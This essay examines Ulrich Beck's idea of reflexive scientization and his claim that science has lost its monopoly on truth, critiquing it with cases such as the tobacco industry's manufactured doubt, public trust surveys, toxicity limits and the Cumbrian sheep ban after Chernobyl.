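# Ulrich Beck on reflexive scientization and science's monopoly on truth

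## What Beck means by reflexive scientization

In the work of the German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1944–2015), reflexive scientization is a phase in the history of science in which scientists study and dispute the products, errors and side effects of earlier science, and question science itself. Beck develops the idea mainly in chapter 7 of *Risk Society*, published in German in 1986 and in English in 1992.

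Beck was a professor of sociology in Munich and also held posts in London and Paris, according to LMU Munich's *Personal Data*. The German edition of *Risk Society* appeared just before the Chernobyl reactor accident, and Social Science Space's *The Author of Risk Society* (2015) recalled that the timing made Beck look prescient. The book sold about 60,000 copies in five years, according to Scott Lash and Brian Wynne's introduction to the English edition. DW's *Sociologist Ulrich Beck dead* (2015) reports translations into 35 languages.

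Part I of the book covers how industrial dangers spread through society, Part II the loosening of class, family and working life, and Part III science and politics. Throughout, Beck argues that the consequences of modern society's own success transform that society, whether or not anyone reflects on them. He calls this thesis reflexive modernization, and reflexive scientization is the part that concerns science. Beck presented all of this as social theory rather than research findings. In the preface he describes trying to catch sight of a future just taking shape, "without any methodological safeguards", and chapter 7 fits that description, with large claims and few cases.

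### Risk, and science's three roles in it

Beck uses "risk" more narrowly than everyday speech does, to mean a danger that comes from human decisions, above all decisions about industry and technology. In earlier times, people feared dangers that came from gods or nature. Beck grants that Columbus took risks too, but these were personal and had a note of bravery about them, unlike the risks of radioactive waste. His leading examples are radioactivity and the toxic substances in air, water and food, which cross borders and can outlast the people who decided to produce them. Mostly nobody can see or smell them. People could smell the hazards in a medieval street, but they need a laboratory to detect a pesticide residue.

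The book formally defines risk slightly differently, as "a systematic way of dealing with hazards and insecurities" that modernization has brought about. Here the word refers to the handling of a danger, while in most of chapter 7 it plainly refers to the danger itself. The inconsistency matters less than one might expect, because Beck holds that these dangers become public only when somebody measures and interprets them. He cites a 1985 report in which Germany's Council of Experts on Environmental Issues described DDT and two other toxic substances in mothers' milk, often in significant concentrations. This finding becomes a risk in Beck's sense only when someone adds a causal account that traces the substances back to industrial production.

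In Beck's terms, science is a cause of risks, the medium in which people define them and a source of solutions to them, and this combination keeps opening new markets for research. Pesticides are an example. Chemists made them, and chemists and physicians detect them in the body and work out their effects. Anyone who wants to get rid of them or find a harmless substitute needs more laboratory research.

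Historians have been less sure than Beck that such dangers distinguish the late twentieth century. In Culver, Egner and colleagues' *Revisiting Risk Society* (2011), a set of essays that grew out of a meeting with Beck in Munich, Lawrence Culver points to the Cold War, when many people expected nuclear weapons to destroy civilization at any moment. Uwe Lübken adds that human decisions have long contributed to "natural" disasters, because people build on floodplains and have engineered many of the forests that burn easily. Both points challenge Beck's dating more than his concept. Nuclear arsenals fit the concept but appeared earlier. A flooded suburb fits it in part, because people chose the site but did not make the river. The argument of Chapter 7 depends only on the narrower case, in which scientific work produces the hazard itself.

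### The two phases

Scientization is the spread of scientific explanation, methods and experts into an area of life. In *primary* scientization, the phase Beck calls truncated, researchers apply science to nature, people and traditions that science did not make, but they do not question its own foundations and effects. In *reflexive* scientization, which he calls complete, they face a world that earlier science has already remade, and doubt extends to science's own products, errors, side effects and claim to know.

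In the first phase, scientists treated every result as open to challenge within their discipline, but presented the same results to outsiders as knowledge that only the ignorant would question. Beck thinks the market was much of the reason for this double standard. Clients pay for knowledge, not for falsified hypotheses, so a profession had to sound certain in public to earn the money that let its members question results among themselves.

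Errors did little damage under these conditions. Science had not yet reshaped the fields it was entering, so people could blame sickness or crisis on wild nature or the grip of tradition. When science was at fault, specialists dealt with the error among themselves. They took a technique's failure as a sign that it needed further development. On this logic, a collapsed bridge is a reason for more engineering and strengthens the engineers' position.

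Beck goes further and attributes science's superiority over folk knowledge in this period mostly to how society organized the handling of mistakes, and little to science making fewer of them. This is hard to accept as it stands, because he doesn't compare error rates and, a sentence earlier, allows that the superiority was sometimes real. But his argument about the second phase depends only on the weaker, plausible claim that handling errors in private protected science's reputation, whatever its actual record.

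Risks disrupt the arrangement because exposing them takes more than one discipline. If a biologist traces the death of birds to a pesticide, chemists can no longer quietly turn the mistake into their own next research programme. Lay people had long objected to industry, often angrily and to little effect, but a scientist who objects has methods and data, and can attack another scientist's work by standards they both accept.

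Rivalry between disciplines would not be enough on its own. Left to themselves, Beck expects, the professions would defend their pet problems and their research funding, and the recognition of a risk would get stuck there. The push has to come from a public alarmed enough to protest. Protesters then find scientists of their own, and counter-expertise comes into being: scientific argument used to contest the findings of established experts. The established experts have to display before everyone the limitations that their colleagues had known about all along. Harm that had passed as a latent side effect, unseen and unintended and so nobody's decision, loses that cover once somebody has investigated it. (What this does to science's monopoly on truth is a further argument, which Beck builds on the distinction between the phases.)

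Beck writes that the first phase was at its height in the nineteenth century and the first half of the twentieth, and that its logic survives today only at the margins, if at all. His example, in a footnote, is family life, which marriage and family counsellors were scientizing when he wrote. Even they were entering a field that earlier professionals had already worked in.

By Beck's own dating, the two phases overlap by decades, because he sees symptoms of the second from the beginning of the twentieth century. In *Theorie und Empirie reflexiver Modernisierung*, Beck and Lau (2005) conceded that people who use the wider scheme of a first and a second modernity are tempted to exaggerate both the unity of each epoch and the contrast between them. The phases seem best understood as two ways of organizing doubt, which can exist side by side in different fields.

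### Two senses of "reflexive"

By "reflexive", Beck chiefly meant that modern society is confronted with the consequences of its own modernization, even if nobody intends or notices this. The sociologists Anthony Giddens and Scott Lash, who published a joint book on reflexive modernization with Beck in 1994, use the word in a sense closer to reflection. Giddens calls modern life reflexive because people keep revising what they do in the light of new knowledge, and Lash wants to add images and symbols to that knowledge. Caetano (2014), in *Reflexivity and social change*, quotes Beck's attempt to distinguish reflection from "reflexivity", which he reserves for an "undesired and unseen" transition. Caetano finds that this makes reflexivity look more like a reflex, and objects that Beck never cleared up the ambiguity.

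With science, though, the two senses are harder to separate. Modernization can undermine its own foundations without anyone noticing, but scientization can become reflexive only if some scientists examine what other scientists have done. Tobita (2016), in *Risk Society and Reflexive Scientization*, a Japanese-language close reading of chapter 7, reaches much the same view using two German words, *Reflex* for the unplanned rebound of side effects on science and *Reflexion* for scientists looking back on their own work. Tobita drops the term used in the book's published Japanese translation, roughly "introspective scientization", because it leaves out the rebound.

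Beck's wording near the end of his chapter supports this reading. He hopes that the "latent reflexivity" of modernization will enter scientific consciousness, which would be a strange hope if reflexivity were conscious from the start. So the self-confrontation comes first, and scientists may or may not then reflect on it. In a conversation published by Culver and colleagues, Beck said that even the best science always produces alternative risks. Reflexive modernization happens in this setting, he said, because the consequences of modernization undermine the institutions that carried it out. He admitted that *Risk Society* had not explained this clearly.

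None of this is a rejection of science, since someone who demands evidence that a pesticide is harmless is holding scientists to a scientific norm. For Beck the second phase is therefore more scientific than the first, and he says the wider process means "not less but more modernity". He also sees the movements that criticize science and progress as products of modernity, and disagrees with those who saw them as a revolt of the irrational. He distanced himself from the postmodernists too. In *The Theory of Reflexive Modernization*, Beck, Bonss and Lau (2003) say that postmodernists only take concepts apart, while they themselves also try to put new ones together.

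The Encyclopedia.com entry *reflexive modernization* reports a long-standing complaint that the idea is too abstract to test, even in principle. Beck comes closest to a testable claim when he discusses the history of environmental protest.

### The scientization of protest

People have campaigned to conserve nature since industrialization began. For a long time, Beck writes, they could not shake off a reputation for backwardness and hostility to progress, although they made only modest demands, such as closing off a wood or protecting a species. These demands cost industry little and did not challenge its principles.

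This changed when the damage became more obvious and scientists interpreted it in a way that owed nothing to the old ideas of conservation. In the United States, these were mainly biologists who studied what industry was doing to living systems and wrote about it for the general public. Beck has in mind above all Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which sold 100,000 copies within three months of its publication in 1962, and Barry Commoner's *Science and Survival*. Books like these gave scattered local grievances a common explanation. Protesters took up the arguments, and an objection to one polluted river could grow into an objection to the conditions of industrial production in general. Beck calls this the scientization of protest, in which people use scientific means to oppose certain uses of science.

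The movement's means changed what it protested about. Anyone can see an oil spill, but the movement increasingly dealt with threats that lay people could neither see nor feel, some of which might do harm only in the next generation. Such threats become visible as threats only through what Beck calls the "sensory organs of science", meaning theories, experiments and measuring instruments. The instruments are generally expensive, and using them takes special training. In extreme cases, people cannot tell from their own experience that they are affected and learn it from scientists. Lay protest still matters in Beck's account, but protesters depend on counter-experts to tell them where to look.

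Beck thinks much anti-science feeling is bitter because the protesters know they depend on the science they are attacking. He offers no evidence for this guess about their motives. He has better grounds for saying that the movement itself became more scientific. Its professional wing gave up much of its earlier reluctance to intervene in nature, and Beck quotes the sociologist Peter Weingart, who observed that ecological demands rested on the newest physics, chemistry, biology and computer simulation. Weingart saw the muesli eaters with their natural-fibre bags as forerunners of a far more thorough scientization of nature.

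The sciences under attack grew as well. Natural scientists and engineers turned many of the public's complaints into research topics, for instance by working out technical distinctions between tolerable and intolerable risks. Beck calls criticism a "motor" of this expansion. Mistakes had also led to more research in the primary phase, but the specialists who made them dealt with them on their own. Now rival disciplines and social movements first argue over the mistakes in public and have a say in what the new research will be about.

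Beck's historical account is thin. He notes that he relied on discussions by Robert C. Mitchell, which he believed to be unpublished. He does not try to separate the effect of the biologists' arguments from that of the worsening pollution, so he cannot show that conservationists would have stayed on the margins without Carson and Commoner. He also calls the case representative of many others and moves straight to the general claim. His point about dependence is better supported because it follows from the nature of the dangers. Someone who cannot perceive a contaminant has to rely on someone who can measure it, whichever side that person is on.

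## The argument that science has lost its monopoly on truth

Beck's central claim about science is that it has lost the sole right to say what is true. He calls this demonopolization, by which he means that society still needs science to settle what counts as true, but science can no longer settle it alone. He spreads the argument over several sections of chapter 7, *Science Beyond Truth and Enlightenment*, and mixes it with much rhetoric, but it can be reconstructed in five steps.

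1. Scientists' own norm is unlimited criticism, under which anyone may challenge any claim.
2. Their authority over outsiders depended on exempting science itself from that norm.
3. Philosophers, historians and sociologists then applied the norm to science and ended the exemption.
4. Meanwhile specialists produced more findings, many of them conditional or in conflict, than any test within science can rank.
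5. Politicians, firms, journalists and citizens therefore have to choose among the findings, and by choosing they help to make what passes for knowledge.

Beck thinks science's exemption from questions about its own foundations was unstable from the start because the dogmas of science, in his terms, carry the standards for their own abolition. A church can forbid such questions without contradicting itself, but scientists can't, because they had claimed the right to ask them when they challenged the church.

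He also assumes that admitting doubt weakens authority, but there is some evidence against this. *The surprising truth about trust in science* (Pearson, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, reports studies in which people found information more trustworthy when it acknowledged uncertainty than when it sounded overconfident. Those studies concern today's public, not the paying clients of a nineteenth-century profession, so Beck may still be right about the history.

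### From Popper to "anything goes"

Beck traces science's self-criticism back to Marx's attack on "bourgeois science", but his main example is twentieth-century philosophy of science. Karl Popper argued that no number of observations can prove a general law, since the next one may contradict it, while a single contrary observation can refute it. On this view, a theory is scientific if an observation could show it to be false. This goes with fallibilism, the attitude that any scientific claim may turn out to be wrong and stays open to revision.

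Beck says that Popper's critics then turned his own criticism against the falsification principle. He doesn't spell out their arguments, but the main one is that an observation that contradicts a theory may itself be mistaken, because the instrument was faulty or the sample contaminated. Anyone who rules this out is relying on other theories, about lenses or chemical reactions, which are fallible too. Falsification therefore depends on a decision to trust some results for the time being, as Popper acknowledged. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, added that scientists had often held on to a successful theory despite contrary results. Beck ends his account with the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, whose phrase "anything goes" he treats as a summary of where the debate had arrived.

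Feyerabend meant something narrower by "anything goes" than Beck suggests. He argued that great scientists had at some point broken every rule of method that philosophers proposed, so anyone who insists on a rule without exceptions is left with the empty rule "anything goes". This is a claim about methods, and it doesn't follow that any result is acceptable. Beck also presents one side's position in a then-unresolved dispute as the verdict of a discipline.

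Beck expects working scientists to be indifferent to all this. He replies that research practice has followed the philosophers "into conjecture, self-doubt and convention". He says facts are answers to questions that somebody could have asked differently, and that another specialist or institute would have come up with a different "reality". He gives no example, although the argument needs evidence here more than anywhere else, and jokes that to prove the point again would be to mutilate a corpse.

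### More findings than anyone can rank

The point about specialization doesn't depend on Feyerabend. Beck describes a flood of detailed results, each valid under its own conditions. Even the usual shortcuts, such as a researcher's reputation, the journal or the institute, no longer help people sort good results from bad. The trouble is partly that findings openly contradict each other, and partly that they often don't address the same question.

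Suppose a ministry has to decide whether to permit a weedkiller. A toxicologist has fed it to rats, an epidemiologist has counted illnesses among farm workers, and an agronomist has estimated how much of the harvest would be lost without it. All three may be right, but none of them has told the minister what to decide. Someone has to combine their results into what Beck calls an "image suitable for action", and that person is usually not a scientist.

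Beck overstates when he says that no testing rules can cope. Researchers have methods for pooling and grading studies of a single question. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988, two years after *Risk Society* appeared in German, assesses evidence across many disciplines. Beck's premise is therefore strong where findings answer different questions, as with the weedkiller, but much weaker where many teams have studied the same question.

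Beck concedes that politicians and businesses have always used science selectively, but he thinks science itself now gives them the means to do so. A minister who ignored the experts once had to appeal to tradition or common sense, but can now appeal to other experts. The choice of advisers may decide a programme before the committee has met. Clients who have watched specialists argue also learn to block an unwelcome result as a professional would, by attacking its method.

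### Necessary but not sufficient

Beck writes that scientific results are becoming "more and more necessary, but at the same time less and less sufficient" for the "socially binding definition of truth". The last phrase refers to what a court, a ministry or the public will treat as true, which may differ from what is true.

A residents' group that believes a factory is poisoning its wells needs measurements to get a hearing, but the factory will present measurements of its own. The outcome then has to depend on something other than science. The factors Beck proposes include the interests of sponsors, a finding's fit with people's political views, and the presenter's persuasiveness and access to the media.

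Beck insists that science lost its monopoly on truth through its success rather than through failure. Scholars accepted the norm of criticism so fully that they applied it to science itself. Research grew until it produced a surplus of findings, and outsiders learned scientific argument well enough to use it against scientists. If bad science were the cause, better science would be the remedy, but on his account further studies may only give each side more findings to choose from.

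However, the contrast between success and failure is too simple. The chemists who developed DDT as an insecticide succeeded in killing insects but did not foresee its other effects, and it was this failure that alarmed people.

### Freed citizens and bought findings

Beck expects the end of the monopoly both to free citizens and to corrupt research. Citizens would escape the "patronizing" dictates of experts, a phrase for which he cites Ivan Illich, a critic of the professions, and more of them could assess science for themselves. He offers the rise in malpractice suits against doctors as a sign that the gap between experts and lay people is narrowing, but gives no figures. Such suits can also multiply because the law or the insurance market has changed, and a patient who gets a second opinion still depends on a doctor. The sociologists Wolfgang Bonß and Heinz Hartmann, whom Beck quotes,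 described the change more soberly, saying that the old difference between lay people and experts becomes a competition between different experts.

Beck calls the other half feudalization, meaning that economic and political interests influence research and choose among its results. The sciences turn into "self-service shops for financially well endowed customers in need of arguments". This can happen without any scientist lying, because customers can pick the results that suit them. More disturbingly, Beck suggests that the selection starts before there are any results, when researchers choose a question or a set of variables partly based on who will pay for the work and what is politically acceptable.

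Prejudice benefits too, because anyone with a couple of stock methodological objections can dismiss any unwelcome finding and still sound scientific. Beck even expects astrology and occultism to flourish, mixed with scraps of research. He thinks debunking will do little against them because their followers formed their beliefs in contact with science and have already heard the criticisms.

The tobacco industry is the obvious test of this argument. In 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the leading American cigarette makers set up a research committee and told the public that nobody had proved the link. They paid for real research, some of it on other possible causes of cancer. Their spokesmen raised objections that any scientist would recognize, such as that a statistical association doesn't prove a cause and that results in mice may not apply to people. In 1969, an internal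 memo at Brown & Williamson, one of the firms, described doubt as the company's product. Oil companies and their allies later used similar methods against climate science.

The tobacco companies' campaign is an excellent example of what Beck describes, customers buying arguments and using fallibilism as their excuse. It fits his explanation less well. He writes that science could count on a believing public until the 1960s, but the campaign began during that period. The companies even relied on the public's belief in science, since they hired scientists so that smokers would listen to them.

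Overspecialized research did not cause the confusion either. By 1964, when the US Surgeon General's report concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, the evidence strongly supported that conclusion, and the tobacco industry had to spend money to make the evidence look divided. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades. A rich client with a strong motive can therefore bring about feudalization without the flood of findings Beck describes.

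### Does fallible mean arbitrary?

To call the tobacco industry's doubt dishonest, one has to be able to say that the evidence already justified a conclusion. Beck makes this difficult by moving from the claim that any finding may be revised to the claim that science now rests on decisions and conventions that "could just as well have turned out differently". The second claim doesn't follow from the first. The claim that smoking causes lung cancer is fallible, because it is possible to say what evidence would count against it. But well-funded people looked for such evidence for decades and didn't find it, so the claim is far better supported than its denial. Popper himself thought scientists had reason to prefer one theory to another if it had survived severe tests.

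Beck's argument is stronger when it concerns the choice of questions. Researchers decide whether to test a pesticide on fish or to examine farm workers, and how many years to go on looking. They could have decided otherwise, and a sponsor may have influenced their choice. But they don't decide whether the fish die. Beck grants this in an easily missed passage, where he says that his argument doesn't rule out objective findings or mean that causal relationships "can be produced politically". This position is hard to reconcile with his remark about a different institute and a different "reality", and it is more defensible.

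Beck also depends on science. His alarm about the DDT in mothers' milk rests on the reports of chemists and toxicologists. Taken literally, his description of science as "incapable of truth" undermines the book, because it would make those reports no more credible than the manufacturer's denial and leave his alarm without a basis.

The claim that science has lost its monopoly on truth makes sense as a statement about public authority, meaning that a finding no longer counts as true for everyone just because a scientist has announced it. Demonopolization requires only this weaker thesis, and the five steps can't support a stronger one.

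### Real dangers and constructed risks

Critics have found the same ambiguity throughout Beck's work. Rasborg (2012), in *'(World) risk society' or 'new rationalities of risk'*, criticizes his notion of risk for being both realist and social constructivist. Realists hold that dangers exist whatever anyone thinks of them, while constructivists study how people come to define something as a danger and set aside or reject the question of what is really there. Rasborg also finds this ambiguity in what Beck says about knowledge and the mass media.

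Other critics have objected mainly to Beck's realism. Kawabata, in the Japanese conference paper *What Is Realism in the Epistemology of Risk?*, lists several of them, including Jeffrey Alexander and Deborah Lupton, and observes that Beck never gave it up. In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* (2009), Beck defends his realism against the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whose position he sums up as "what cannot be controlled is not real", and accuses Luhmann of making the reality of global risks disappear. A page later, Beck writes that threats are not "things", which is why people fight over their definition.

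A partial way out is to separate the hazard from the risk. In *Living in the world risk society*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, Beck (2006) defined risk as the anticipation of catastrophe. People construct the anticipation, but the catastrophe may still be real when it comes. But Beck also said that without symbols and mass media risks "are nothing at all", and his opening example counts against this. CFCs, used as coolants, had been around for about 45 years when the chemists Rowland and Molina proposed in 1974 that they destroy the ozone layer. Nobody had anticipated the danger, but it already existed. Beck can call it a hazard that was not yet a risk, but then the hazard is what matters to the people the ozone layer protects.

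On climate change, the later Beck took the realist side. He told the London audience that whoever believes in not-knowing, "like the US government", increases the danger of climate catastrophe. The abstract of a Harvard talk by Beck (2008) refers to "growing certainty" that climate change is human-made. The epigraph to his 2007 book on global risk is stronger. It quotes Müller-Jung, who commented on that year's IPCC report and declared the academic debate about climate change over. Beck's use of the quotation suggests that he approved of it, but does not quite amount to a claim of his own.

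By then his complaint was about politics. In *Climate for Change, or How to Create a Green Modernity*, Beck (2010) called the discourse on climate policy so far "expert and elitist". Someone can consistently accept the scientists' account of the cause and refuse to leave the response to them. This position fits the weaker thesis about public authority but is harder to reconcile with the rhetoric of 1986. On that earlier account, a government that preferred doubt was choosing among the scientific claims available to it. By 2006 Beck was saying that such a government had made a wrong and dangerous choice.

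### Has the public stopped believing scientists?

Chapter 7 also contains a plain factual claim, that science is suffering a "rapid diminution of its public credibility". Beck gives no figures for it. (Whether publics ever trusted experts as fully as he assumes is a separate dispute.)

The longest series comes from the United States. Pearson reports that in the General Social Survey, the share of Americans with at least some confidence in the scientific community stayed above 80 per cent from 1973 to 2024. The series starts too late to show whether people believed in science more in the 1950s, but it shows no loss of credibility in the years when Beck thought one was happening.

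The decline was recent, with the share expressing "a great deal" of confidence falling sharply in 2022. In separate polling by the Pew Research Center, confidence that scientists act in the public's interest dropped from 87 per cent in 2020 to 73 per cent in 2023. The latest figure, from Pew's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science*, is 77 per cent. Republicans account for most of the change. Their confidence fell from 85 to 65 per cent between 2020 and 2025, while Democrats' confidence hardly changed. Trust in the police, business leaders and elected officials also fell over the same period. The pandemic and party politics explain this pattern better than the spread of fallibilism does.

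Outside America, trust in scientists is mostly moderate. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, gave the same online questionnaire to 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. Respondents rated scientists highest for competence and lowest for openness to other people's views. The team ran the survey only once, so the results can't show a trend, and an online survey misses many people in countries where few have internet access.

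Wissenschaft im Dialog's *Science Barometer 2025* (2025) found that 54 per cent of 2,011 respondents in Germany, Beck's own country, had high or very high trust in science. The organizers call this stable, while Erasmus Magazine's *Greater trust in science, but not among everyone* (2025) presents Germany as a striking case of decline. The two use different baselines. German trust stood at 50 per cent in 2017 and 61 per cent in 2021, during the pandemic, so it has fallen from a peak to near its old level. The survey moved from telephone to online in 2025, but a parallel telephone poll gave 53 per cent. Britain looks worse. Pearson cites a survey in which the share of people trusting science "a lot" fell from 63 per cent in 2020 to 34 per cent, though 84 per cent still had at least some trust.

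High trust in scientists doesn't by itself refute demonopolization. People may respect scientists and still have to decide which of them to believe. Thirty-eight per cent of the British respondents said there was now too much information to know what is true about science, which is close to what Beck described as a flood of findings. Cologna and colleagues also warn that a small distrustful minority can affect how policymakers use evidence, particularly if it includes powerful people.

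The surveys do count against the idea that doubt about scientific method has spread to the public. Three quarters of the respondents in the 68 countries agreed that scientific methods are the best way to find out whether something is true. *A science confidence gap* (Achterberg, de Koster and van der Waal, 2017) analysed a representative survey of 2,006 Americans from 2014 and found that some people placed great trust in scientific methods and principles but distrusted scientific institutions. The gap between trust in methods and trust in institutions was widest among the less educated. The data did not support the researchers' hypotheses from reflexive-modernization theory. Anomie, here meaning discontent with modern culture, fitted the data better and was associated with both distrust of institutions and trust in methods.

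Any objection such people have to science is closer to Beck's fear of feudalization than to his philosophy. Erasmus Magazine reports that the distrustful group in the Netherlands has grown since 2021 to 14.6 per cent, and that its members often worry about the influence of companies and other funders. Few Dutch people trust the outsiders whom Beck calls co-producers of knowledge. The Rathenau Institute's *Public trust in science* reports that more than 60 per cent trust the conclusions scientists draw from research, while 15 per cent trust the conclusions of non-scientists such as journalists and 9 per cent trust the way politicians use research in making policy.

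## Who may judge whether something is dangerous

When residents object to a reactor that engineers have declared safe, the engineers often blame ignorance. In Beck's caricature, they regard the public as first-semester engineering students, hard-working but clueless, who will calm down once somebody explains the technical details. Beck thinks the two sides often disagree about how much harm people should put up with. An expert who calls a danger acceptable has to assume an answer to that question, and technical training gives nobody the authority to settle it.

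Beck treats this assumption partly as a factual claim about the population, so people can show that it is false by objecting. Experts who then call the objectors irrational are protecting their assumption from the evidence. This is why Beck says that "there is no expert on risk".

However, people's tolerance of a danger is not a reliable guide to whether they should have to tolerate it. Beck himself notes that people tolerate more when they might otherwise lose their income. But his point about authority still holds, because a toxicologist is no better placed than anyone else to say what people should accept.

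The remark goes too far if it also covers the likelihood of harm. Beck says that, strictly speaking, even accidents can't refute a forecast of safety, because the forecast only states a probability. This is true of a single accident. But if engineers expect one meltdown in a million years of operation and several reactors melt down within a few decades, their forecast was almost certainly wrong. Campbell and Currie (2006), in *Against Beck*, accuse him of distorting the use of probability in risk analysis and of trying and failing to equate risk with the perception of risk. Beck does write that the distinction between the two is losing its justification. Campbell and Currie hold that risk really exists and that people can be wrong about it, and Beck's own alarm about DDT depends on the same premise.

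Researchers who study risk perception compare people's "subjective" estimates with an "objective" risk, which they calculate from probabilities and the size of the harm. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson doubts that this simple model captures everything essential.

Beck distinguishes scientific rationality, the way experts reason about a danger, from social rationality, the way the people exposed to it reason. Reactor safety studies estimate the probability of certain accidents. Opponents of nuclear power ask about operator error, the spread of nuclear weapons, and the one accident that would affect generations not yet born. The experts are therefore answering different questions from the ones the public asks.

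Beck nevertheless thinks each side needs the other. Protesters depend on scientists' instruments and arguments, as the environmental movement did, and risk researchers owed much of their funding to the protests. Adapting Kant's phrase, Beck calls scientific rationality without social rationality "empty" and social rationality without scientific rationality "blind".

### The coughing children

Pseudo-croup is a swelling of the airway that makes small children cough and struggle to breathe, mostly at night. Beck cites a magazine report that by 1985, parents in Germany had formed more than 100 groups that blamed air pollution for the attacks. He writes that investigators had found attacks surprisingly frequent when sulphur dioxide reached 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air for a short time. By his figures, German rules allowed twice that amount, or four times the World Health Organization's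 short-term value.

The parents also discovered that the air met the German limit only because officials averaged the peaks in badly polluted districts with readings from wooded suburbs. Suppose the readings in three districts are 700, 200 and 150 micrograms. The average is 350, which is below the limit of 400, but children in the first district breathe air that exceeds it. The parents replied that their children were "not getting sick from the average value".

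Their two complaints need different kinds of support. Viruses cause most croup, and a parent at the bedside can't tell how much the air contributed to an attack, so the claim about 200 micrograms depends on the investigators' findings. But nobody needs medical training to object to the averaging. An average measures the harm to a whole town correctly only if harm rises in proportion to concentration, and even then it doesn't show who suffers.

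### From hamsters to people

An acceptable level is the officially permitted concentration of a harmful substance. Beck objects to the permission itself. He says that people used to take it for granted that they should not poison one another, and that a limit turns this into a rule about how much poisoning is allowed. Campbell and Currie reject this objection, and it is easy to agree with them. Arsenic, for example, occurs naturally in some groundwater, so somebody has to decide how much is too much even where no factory has polluted the water.

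Beck has better objections to the way officials set the limits. They regulate one substance at a time, although people absorb many at once and some may strengthen the effects of others. He imagines a gang of poisoners standing before their victim and asking for an acquittal because each of them stayed below the limit. A substance missing from the list is not regulated at all. Assessing a new compound usually took three or four years, he writes, and in the meantime firms could use it without restriction.

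His main example is TCDD, the dioxin that escaped from a chemical plant at Seveso in Italy in 1976. By Beck's figures, guinea pigs are ten to twenty times as sensitive to it as mice, and 3,000 to 5,000 times as sensitive as hamsters. He asks how anyone can work out from such results what dose people can tolerate. He scoffs at the "safety factor" that officials use, but doesn't say how large it is.

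The safety factor is often 100 by convention. Toxicologists find the highest dose that does the animals no observable harm, then divide it by ten in case people are more sensitive than the animals, and by ten again in case some people are more sensitive than others. If hamsters tolerate 5,000 units of TCDD, the limit for people is 50 units. But a guinea pig that is 5,000 times as sensitive tolerates only one unit, so that limit is 50 times what the guinea pig can tolerate. Starting from the guinea pig would give a limit of a hundredth of a unit. With Beck's lower figure of 3,000, the hamster-based limit is still 30 times what the guinea pig can tolerate.

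The species differ this much in the single dose that kills them, but much less in some of TCDD's other effects. Regulators also normally start from the most sensitive suitable species, so Beck's comparison with a lottery is unfair. Still, no experiment establishes that they should divide by 100 rather than by 50 or 1,000, so the choice depends on how cautious they decide to be.

Beck adds that the decisive experiment takes place on the population and nobody records the results. Firms release a substance, and anyone it harms has to notice the harm and prove the cause. Seveso is an exception, because researchers followed the exposed residents for decades after the notorious accident there. Most people exposed to small amounts of a chemical are not followed this way.

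### How much proof is enough?

Several chimneys may pollute the same air, and the illnesses that follow may also have other causes. So Beck argues that anyone who demands strict proof that a particular factory made a particular person ill will dismiss most of the harm that industry does. Scientists who are slow to assert a connection protect their reputations, but if the connection is real, the pollution continues to harm people while the scientists wait.

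A ministry can act on weaker evidence than a scientist would need for proof. Suppose a filter costs 1 million marks and would prevent 20 million marks' worth of illness if the suspicion against a factory is correct. The filter is worth buying once the chance of that exceeds one in twenty, far below what researchers would require to call the link established. They can truthfully say "not proven" while the ministry orders the filter. Officials make the error Beck has in mind when they treat "not proven" as if it meant "harmless".

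Beck admires the Japanese courts, which accepted statistical correlations between pollution and disease as evidence that the pollution caused the disease, and made firms pay large damages. In the best-known air pollution case, at Yokkaichi in 1972, a court held six companies jointly liable for residents' asthma.

Beck says much less about the drawbacks of a looser standard of proof. He compares loosening it to a dam bursting, because society could hardly cope with all the harms that would then be recognized, but he uses this mainly to explain why the authorities resist. Some of the recognized harms would also be false. Families near a factory may be poorer and live in damper homes than families elsewhere, and a court that relies on the raw correlation between illness and living near the factory may make the factory pay for illness caused by damp. If a ministry bans a harmless pesticide, farmers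 may switch to a more harmful one. A regulator can reasonably require less evidence to order a factory to install a filter than a court requires to award damages, but Beck discusses proof as if both decisions required the same standard.

### What the farm workers and sheep farmers knew

The parents in Beck's example get a hearing by collecting data and arguing as scientists do. Brian Wynne, the sociologist who introduced the English edition with Scott Lash, thinks that people can know things experts don't, even without becoming counter-experts. In *¿Pueden las ovejas pastar seguras?* (2004), the Spanish translation of an essay from the mid-1990s, Wynne complains that Beck and Giddens treat the world outside the expert professions as if it contained no knowledge of its own. The complaint is only partly fair to Beck, who calls the parents "small, private alternative experts" and says that social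 criticism of industry came before scientific research into its risks. But he also says that the parents' experiences count for nothing as long as they conflict with established science, and he doesn't explain how such experience could correct the science.

In their introduction, Lash and Wynne describe British farm workers who said that herbicides were making them ill. The government asked its Pesticides Advisory Committee to investigate. The members, mostly toxicologists, consulted the laboratory literature and found no risk. The workers returned with more medical cases, which the committee dismissed as anecdotal. After further protests, the committee again found no danger, but this time only if manufacturers produced the herbicide correctly and workers used it correctly. Small variations in the production process could contaminate it with dioxins.

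The workers knew that people rarely met the second condition. Instructions were often missing or illegible, proper spraying equipment unavailable, and protective clothing inadequate. Under pressure to finish the job, people sprayed in any weather. A farmers' representative called the committee's assumptions "Cloud-cuckoo-land from behind the laboratory bench".

Lash and Wynne don't name the herbicide, but it was probably 2,4,5-T, which could contain TCDD. In June 1982, the agriculture minister told Parliament that the ministry did no research of its own into the effects of 2,4,5-T on farm workers and relied on the committee to review other people's studies (Hansard, *HC Deb 21 June 1982 vol 26 c31W*, 1982). A month later, the minister was still waiting for the committee's view of evidence published since its report of December 1980 (Hansard, *HC Deb 26 July 1982 vol 28 c367W*, 1982).

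The longer case began in May 1986, when rain deposited radioactive caesium from Chernobyl on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Drawing on interviews with the hill farmers, Wynne reports in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* that scientists first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June, the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas and said the ban would last about three weeks. The scientists assumed the sheep would take in the caesium only once and excrete half of it every 20 days. But the contamination did not fall as predicted, and the government indefinitely extended the ban, which then covered more than 4,000 British farms. In Cumbria, the number of restricted farms fell from about 500 to 150 within three months, but those 150 remained restricted for years.

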